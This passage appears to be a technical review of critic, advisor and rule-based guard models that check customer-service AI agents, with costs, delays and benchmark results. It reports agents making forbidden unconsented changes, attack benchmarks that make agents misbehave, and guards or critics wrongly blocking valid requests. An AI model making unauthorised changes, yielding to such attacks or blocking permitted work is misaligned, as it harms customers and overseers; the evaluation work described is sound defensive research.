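Polezhaev and colleagues' method, Caddie, addresses this by comparing comments on the same unfinished run. The software stops the agent at a random step, and a 4-billion-parameter critic writes 16 comments. The agent then continues to the end once with each. If Rᵢ is the final score after comment i, the comment's advantage is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

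Suppose four of the 16 continuations succeed. The comments before those four get an advantage of about +1.7, and the comments before the other 12 get about −0.6. Training makes the first set of comments more likely and the second less likely. It can therefore penalize a bad comment in a run that fails, which never happens in Asym-AC. If all 16 continuations succeed or all fail, the software discards all 16.

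On multi-step questions with the relevant passages supplied, adding a critic trained this way raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. With the same critic untrained, the agent reached only 23.3%. When Polezhaev and colleagues instead trained the agent itself on the task, it reached 49.7%, only slightly more than with training only the critic. Adding a newly trained critic to the trained agent raised its success rate to 63.6%.

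The comparison ranks comments against each other but never against making no comment, so if every comment does harm, the least harmful ones still get a positive advantage. This matters for a critic in customer service. Polezhaev and colleagues tried using the success rate of continuations without a comment as the baseline to subtract. Validation scores rose faster at first but later fell behind, and the team kept the simpler version. The scores came from only 20 tasks and had no error bars, so it is still unclear which version is better. A company worried about disruptions could start with the no-comment baseline, since it penalises a comment that leaves the actor worse off.

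The method needs an environment the software can restore to the same state 16 times. For Asym-AC, stopping at the calls the trigger covers would also make more sense than stopping at a random step, which might be a greeting.

#### Learning only from corrections that matter

*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with current proprietary actors. It trains Qwen3-8B advisors for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before each response, the advisor either gives advice or abstains. Unlike a critic, it doesn't see a proposed action, so its job is harder in that respect.

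The advisor learns from the final reward and from corrections. After an imperfect run, another model identifies up to five decisions and explains what advice would have been better. Some of these corrections would not change the result. In Agrawal and colleagues' example, an agent searches reliably for flights but guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. Advice to look up the passenger would fix the error, but better advice on searching would not.

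To choose among the corrections, the advisor predicts the actor's recorded response twice, with its original advice and without it. The score is

c = average over the response's tokens of [log P(token with advice) − log P(token without advice)]

A value of c far from zero suggests that advice at this point affects the actor. The method keeps a correction when the size of c exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using advice from unrelated tasks. It also keeps every marked decision where the advisor had abstained, because c is always zero there. The calculation uses the advisor's probabilities, so it doesn't need access to the actor's.

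Agrawal and colleagues also explain mathematically why useless corrections can do harm. As the advisor improves, it prevents more of the failures that good advice can prevent, so a growing share of the corrections comes from failures that no advice can change. In their simplified model, training on corrections alone stops changing the advisor once its log-odds of choosing the useful advice equal the average log-odds in the corrections. Suppose useful corrections favour that advice by 80 to 20 and useless ones are neutral. If half the corrections at that point are useless, the advisor chooses the useful advice 67% of the time, compared with 74% if a quarter are useless.

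On the multi-turn tool-use tasks of BFCL, Claude scored 54.9% alone, 54.2% with an untrained advisor, 58.9% with an advisor trained only on reward, and 63.1% with the full method. It scored 59.7% when the advisor learned from every correction and 60.6% when the advisor learned from a random selection about as large as the full method's. Gemini's results followed the same pattern, so the choice of corrections mattered more than their number.

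Agrawal and colleagues then tested the same advisors on τ²-bench without further training. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Actor and domain | Alone | Untrained advisor | Trained on reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, airline | 84.0 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini, retail | 58.2 | 55.8 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini, telecom | 91.5 | 83.3 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| Claude, airline | 87.3 | 77.3 | 82.7 | 88.0 |
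| Claude, retail | 57.9 | 51.8 | 59.6 | 64.9 |
| Claude, telecom | 92.7 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 93.3 |

The untrained advisor lowered every score, by as much as ten points. An untrained critic of the same size had helped Claude 4 Sonnet in Asym-AC, but that actor was weaker and the critic could read its proposals before commenting. Training on reward alone left three of the six scores below the actor's own. The full method helped most clearly on retail tasks and on Gemini's airline tasks. On telecom tasks and Claude's airline tasks, it mostly just avoided lowering the scores, and its gains of less than a point are well within the variation between runs.

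### When the actor changes

Asym-AC's data come from tasks that Claude 4 Sonnet failed and from that model's responses to criticism. A new actor will fail different tasks and may respond differently to the same comment.

Other trained helpers have kept part of their benefit when paired with a new actor. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their critic with a 4-billion-parameter agent, then used it with three larger ones. It raised success by 9.3 to 13.2 points when the passages were supplied with the questions, and by 0.8 to 6.2 points when the agents had to search Wikipedia. *How to Train Your Advisor* likewise reports that an advisor trained with an inexpensive model can then help a frontier one.

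Polezhaev and colleagues also tested question-answering critics on customer service tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the critic trained on Wikipedia search raised success on 40 τ³-bench retail tasks from 50.3% to 58.1%, and on 20 airline tasks from 74.4% to 78.1%, a gain of only six episodes. But a trained critic isn't always safe to use on new tasks. Agent-RRM, an evaluator that other researchers had trained on a teacher's critiques and scores, lowered the same agent's airline success to 49.4%.

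Agrawal and colleagues tested a switch from one proprietary model family to another, the change a company is most likely to make. Their transferred advisors scored 3.1 points higher in both directions than transferred advisors trained on reward alone, but lower than advisors trained for the new actor. The choice of training points may also affect transfer. Polezhaev and colleagues found that the critic transferred less consistently if the agent decided when to ask for help during training, perhaps because different agents ask at different points.

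After a change of actor, the old critic is therefore still a reasonable candidate, but the company needs to measure its recoveries and disruptions again with the new actor. The company can rerun the first half of the pipeline at the same time. If the new actor passes most of the old hard tasks in its five solo runs, the old examples no longer represent its mistakes, and the company needs harder tasks before it can train a replacement critic.

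## Costs, delay and the alternatives to a small critic

A critic costs money in every conversation, including the many in which it has nothing to correct. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that review adds computation and delay, but they measured neither. A company has to estimate both before it can compare a critic with other ways to spend the same money.

### What one conversation costs

Conversations in the critic's training data averaged about six reviews on airline tasks, seven on retail and two on UserBench. These were all hard tasks, so ordinary conversations may need fewer. Each review adds a call to the critic and, under the published pseudocode, a second call to the actor even after an approval. With n reviews and m revisions, the added cost is

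n × (price of a critic call) + m × (price of an extra actor call)

The models in Asym-AC are not on the price list used here, so the example below uses Qwen3.7-Max as the actor and Qwen3.7-Plus as the critic. Prices are in dollars per million tokens (pieces of words). They are the Alibaba rates from September 2026 that *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used to cost its experiments. Cached input is text that repeats the start of a recent request.

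| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max (actor) | 1.791 | 0.358 | 5.373 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (critic) | 0.299 | 0.060 | 1.194 |

Suppose the actor makes 20 calls per conversation. In each call it reads 8,000 tokens, 7,000 of them cached, and writes 200. The critic reviews seven proposals, reading 8,000 tokens and writing 300 each time. To revise a proposal, the actor reads 8,000 cached tokens plus 500 new ones (the proposal and the comment) and writes 200.

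| Cost per conversation | Published design | Leaner design |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's 20 ordinary calls | 10.7 cents | 10.7 cents |
| Seven reviews by the critic | 1.9 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Extra actor calls | 3.4 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Increase over the actor alone | 49% | 14% |

The leaner design makes two changes to the software. It executes approved actions unchanged, so the actor revises only after an objection, which happened about 1.5 times per conversation in the retail training data. It also moves the proposed action to the end of the critic's prompt. The published prompt puts the action before the policy and the conversation, which then can't be read from the cache because the action is new each time.

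In the published design, the extra calls to the actor cost more than the critic does, so avoiding needless revisions would save more than using a cheaper critic. The critic would account for a larger share of the cost if it reasoned at length, because writing 2,000 tokens per review instead of 300 would add 1.4 cents.

A fine-tuned critic may also need its own server, which costs the same whether it is busy or idle. If the server costs $2 an hour, it has to handle about 265 conversations an hour to match the leaner design's 0.8 cents per conversation. Collecting training data on 1,000 hard tasks, with ten runs per task, would add about $1,340 at these prices. That excludes the cost of the simulated customer and of the easy tasks that the filter discards.

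If a critic in the leaner design raised the success rate by seven percentage points, as the fine-tuned one did on retail tasks, each extra success would cost about 21 cents. With a gain of one point, each would cost about $1.50. Either amount may be less than the cost of having an employee finish a failed request. Delay and the successes a critic turns into failures are therefore more likely reasons to reject it than its price.

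### How long the customer waits

*Reinforced Agent* reports the delay from adding a GPT-4o reviewer to a GPT-4o agent. The average τ²-bench conversation took 384 seconds with the reviewer and 159 without it. The slowest 5% took at least 988 seconds with the reviewer and at least 469 without it. The agent took about 40 turns per conversation, with 0.96 reviews per turn, so each review added about six seconds, including any revision. On BFCL's single requests, the average time rose from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds, which works out to about five seconds per review.

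If each review took six seconds, seven reviews would add about 40 seconds to a conversation and two would add 12. A smaller critic should respond faster unless it reasons at length. The Apple set-up also allowed up to five rounds of feedback, while Asym-AC allows one.

Customers may tolerate a pause after confirming a booking more easily than one before every reply, which is another reason to review mainly state-changing calls. Those calls have to wait for the critic's verdict. If the company also wants to review look-ups, the software can run them during the review, because a wrong look-up changes no records.

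### The actor checking itself

The simplest alternative is to have the actor check its own proposals, as in Jiang and colleagues' adaptation of CRITIC. The original method used tools such as search engines and code interpreters to find errors. The adapted version relies on worked examples. Like Asym-AC, it allows one correction per review, which makes it the closest comparison in the paper.

On τ-bench, self-checking scored 1.3 points above the actor alone and 1.9 below the untrained critic. The untrained critic's lead has an approximate 95% interval of −3.2 to 7.0, so the result doesn't show that a second model is better than self-checking. The fine-tuned critic led self-checking by 4.2 points on τ-bench (−0.9 to 9.2) and by 5.6 on UserBench (2.9 to 8.3). The case for a separate critic is therefore stronger if the company will train it.

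Self-checking needs no second model. If the actor writes its criticism and its revised action in one call, seven checks cost about 4.1 cents in the example above, excluding the worked examples. That is less than the cost of the published critic design but nearly three times the cost of the leaner one.

Three other rows in the same comparison are harder to use.

| Method | Retail (%) | Airline (%) | Average (%) | What differs from Asym-AC |
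|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71.3 | 50.4 | 60.9 | Same actor, no review |
| xLAM-2-70b | 67.1 | 45.2 | 56.2 | Another model replaces the actor |
| IRMA | 58.3 | 47.2 | 52.8 | Reworded input, and possibly another actor or set-up |
| Fine-tuned critic | 76.5 | 54.4 | 65.5 | – |

ReAct has the actor write out its reasoning between actions. It is a fair comparison because it uses the same actor. Its gain of 0.9 points over the actor alone is well within the noise.

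Jiang and colleagues write that every method used Claude 4 Sonnet as the actor, but in the xLAM-2-70b row, xLAM, an open model with 70 billion parameters, is the agent. They took its scores from an earlier paper. This row shows what a company might get by replacing the proprietary model with one it can train. The pipeline that supplied xLAM's training dialogues also supplied those for the τ-bench critics, so similar dialogues can train either a large agent or a small critic.

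IRMA rewrites the user's messages to help the agent follow the policy. Its average score is seven points below that of Claude alone, which would mean that the rewriting did serious harm if the set-ups were the same. But the paper doesn't make clear whether Jiang and colleagues ran IRMA themselves. IRMA's scores have three decimal places, like xLAM's, while the other rows have four, so they may also come from another paper. The row is therefore weak evidence about whether the rewriting helps or harms.

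### Rules in code

Many local checks need no model. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) encoded the enforceable parts of the three τ²-bench policies as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them.

The software checks every tool call before it runs and allows the call only if four conditions hold:

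- At least one rule permits this kind of action.
- Every requirement that applies is met.
- No prohibition applies.
- No rule fails to evaluate, for example because a record is missing.

The last condition prevents missing data from counting as permission. For example, a rule that allows a change unless the order has shipped should not approve the change when the shipping status is blank. Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has read the order's status. If a rule requires the customer's agreement, the confirmation must match the exact action and can be used only once.

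Sankar and colleagues prove that the program's decisions agree with a separate mathematical definition of the rules. The proof doesn't show that the rules express the company's policy correctly.

The researchers tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 τ²-bench tasks, running each task once per condition. Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the guard they executed none, which follows from its design. The true number without the guard is probably far higher than 33, because the researchers couldn't check consent in recorded conversations. The guard stopped 338 attempted changes because the customer hadn't confirmed them.

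The effect on task success was less favourable.

| Domain | No guard (%) | Call refused without explanation (%) | Call refused with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Airline | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Telecom | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| All | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

Sankar and colleagues report no significant change overall when the agent receives feedback, but retail success fell by 7.9 points (approximate 95% interval 3 to 13). A likely cause is a retail rule that allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and was involved in 158 stopped calls. A fault in handling price precision caused another 72 stops. Like a critic's false objections, such errors can block valid actions, and the proofs don't catch them. Before switching on its rules, a company should therefore replay past valid actions through them.

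Feedback consists of the violated rule and a hint. This feedback raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%, consistent with the earlier evidence that specific messages work better than blocking an action without explanation.

The software can also search for a corrected call. It found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, taking a median of two milliseconds. Eighteen of these alternatives replaced a travel certificate with a card on a flight change, almost the same correction that Asym-AC's critic prompted in the Las Vegas booking. Sankar and colleagues ran this search only on recorded refusals, so its effect on live conversations is unknown.

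They also compared LEANGUARD with ToolSafe, a trained guard model that comments on individual tool calls, the closest of their comparisons to a small critic. ToolSafe lowered the share of conversations with a detectable violation only from 2.0% to 1.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Progent, which expresses permissions as symbolic rules, didn't lower it at all. The test favours LEANGUARD because LEANGUARD's own rules define what counts as a violation.

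A second benchmark, DTap, tests whether attackers can make an agent misbehave. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, the guarded agents had no permission to change records, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely needed such changes, the success rate on those tasks stayed at 75%, while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

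The guard allowed no state-changing call in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount. Rules on tool calls also miss wrong refusals, which a critic can catch if messages also trigger it. The two methods therefore work well together, since code can first check the fields in a call and the critic can then handle questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed.

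### Several drafts and a choice

A judge can choose among several drafts before any of them runs, instead of commenting on one proposal. Choosing among whole conversations is practical only when the conversations have changed nothing and no customer has to repeat themselves. Vasudev and colleagues' question-answering tests met these conditions, and always picking the better of two runs would have beaten intervention there.

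The Apple researchers compared using comments with choosing among five drafts. Their grader scored each draft from 0 to 1 and selected the one with the highest score.

| Method | Airline (%) | Retail (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 42.0 | 62.9 | 41.2 |
| Comments, basic prompt | 40.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 |
| Grading five drafts, detailed prompt | 46.7 | 65.8 | 48.8 |

*Reinforced Agent* favours comments because they have the higher average. Grading did better on airline and retail, although both leads are within the noise. A company with similar tasks has reason to test both methods.

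Extra drafts are expensive when the actor is an expensive model. In the earlier example, four extra drafts at each of seven turns would add about 11 cents, doubling the cost of the conversation, not counting the judge. Extra drafts make most sense for a few important decisions, such as the final hotel recommendation.

### What coding agents show about separate critics

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of ways to spend money on checking. They tested 17 designs with seven coding models, using about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to existing software), with three trials per task. Qwen3.7-Plus was the separate critic throughout. The table shows average gains in percentage points and cost as a multiple of the unaided agent's.

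| Designs | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify, at the start (2) | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-checks when the agent tries to finish (8) | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
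| Review by the separate critic (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

In the expensive self-checks, the software rejected the finished work and told the agent to continue, which typically took another 12 to 19 steps. A gentler version prompted the agent to recheck its work somewhat earlier, and gained 4.8 and 4.1 points at 1.13 and 1.20 times the baseline cost. Self-checking therefore doesn't always cost much more than a critic. The averages have a margin of error of about five points either way, and some of the differences between designs could be due to chance.

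Zhang and colleagues also asked people to compare the results of 18 visual tasks, such as building a small game, without knowing which design had produced them. People preferred the versions made with the critic to those the agent made alone by a net 13 to 24 points, compared with −3 to 3 for the other designs tested.

The critic's main advantage was that it could run its own tests. In one task, an agent wrote a pattern for finding dates in a log file and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the IP address, found that the pattern missed it, and returned the failing case. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed the task.

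Adding critics was cheaper than adding rounds of revision. On Terminal-Bench, the agent reached 62.7% accuracy with one critic, at $0.47 per trial. It reached 65.8% at $0.62 with four critics, whose findings the software combined before a single revision, and 66.1% at $0.77 with four successive rounds. The critics cost about the same in the last two designs, but the successive rounds cost more overall because they reran the main agent. Extra rounds can also lower scores, as when a second round reduced one model's score from 60.7% to 58.3%.

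This suggests that in customer service, a cheap critic can improve a more expensive agent, and that the software should avoid calling that agent again without good reason. A reminder in the agent's instructions to check the policy before each change is also worth trying first, because it costs almost nothing.

The gains from coding critics are unlikely to be as large in conversation. A critic that only reads a conversation has no failing test to show the actor. The nearest equivalents are a read-only look-up or a trial run on a copy of the records. Coding critics also review finished work that the agent can still repair, whereas a conversation may need several decisions reviewed, each before it takes effect. The cost multiples don't carry over either, because seven reviews add proportionally far more to a short chat than one review adds to a long coding run. Reviews in a chat also keep a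 customer waiting, which they don't in a coding run.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the agent's changes rather than the full record of the agent's work, which raised the critic's cost by 29–43% without consistently improving results. In customer service, however, the critic needs the conversation because it contains the customer's requests and consent.

### A stronger actor or a stronger reviewer

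Upgrading the actor may improve results more than any critic. In Asym-AC, the fine-tuned critic added seven points to Claude 4 Sonnet's score on τ-bench retail. AnotherWrapper lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on the same benchmark, 22 points above Sonnet's unaided score, though the test set-ups may differ. An upgrade also adds no review delay and sometimes no cost. Alibaba, for instance, charges the same for Qwen3.8-Max as for the older Qwen3.7-Max.

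A company could also reverse Asym-AC's arrangement by having a cheap actor talk to the user and a stronger model review the actor's important actions. With DeepSeek V4-Flash as the actor and Qwen3.7-Max as the reviewer, the earlier example would cost about 5 cents per conversation, less than half the price of using Qwen3.7-Max as the actor. If the prompt's order prevents caching, the cost rises to about 12 cents and the saving disappears.

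Evidence on quality is limited. Sawarni and colleagues found that a strong reviewer helped GPT-5 nano, but their experiment did not compare that pair with a strong actor working alone. On BFCL, with GPT-4o as the actor, using the reasoning model o3-mini as the reviewer instead of GPT-4o raised accuracy by only 0.8 points where a tool was needed and 0.6 points where none was.

Zhang and colleagues report results for actors both more expensive and cheaper than the critic, whose output costs $1.19 per million tokens. The next table shows the gains averaged over their four critic designs.

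| Actor | Output price ($ per million tokens) | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 5.37 | 14.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.37 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.18 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 4.03 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3.58 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.25 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The critic helped least with the only actor clearly cheaper than itself. Price is a poor measure of ability, and each actor's baseline rests on fewer than 100 trials per benchmark, so this result is only a reason not to assume that a more expensive reviewer can make up for a cheap actor's weaknesses. The cheap actor also writes every message to the customer, and a reviewer that reads only state-changing calls won't correct those messages.

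### Which option to try first

The choice depends mainly on where the agent's errors occur and whether anything can be undone.

| Situation | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The actor is an older model | A newer actor, tested on the company's own tasks | It may still break company-specific rules |
| The error is visible in the fields of a call or record | Rules in code | A rule that is stricter than the policy |
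| The check depends on what the customer said or agreed to | A small critic before state-changing calls | False objections |
| The actor wrongly refuses requests in plain messages | A critic that also reviews refusals | More delay and more chances to object wrongly |
| The decision is important and nothing has run yet | Several drafts and a judge | The cost of extra actor calls |
| The critic can test the result before delivery | A separate critic with access to tools | Tests that alter live records |
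| Most requests are simple and the budget is tight | A cheap actor with a stronger reviewer | Poor messages that nobody reviews |
| There is no time or money for extra calls | A reminder in the actor's instructions | Small and uneven gains |
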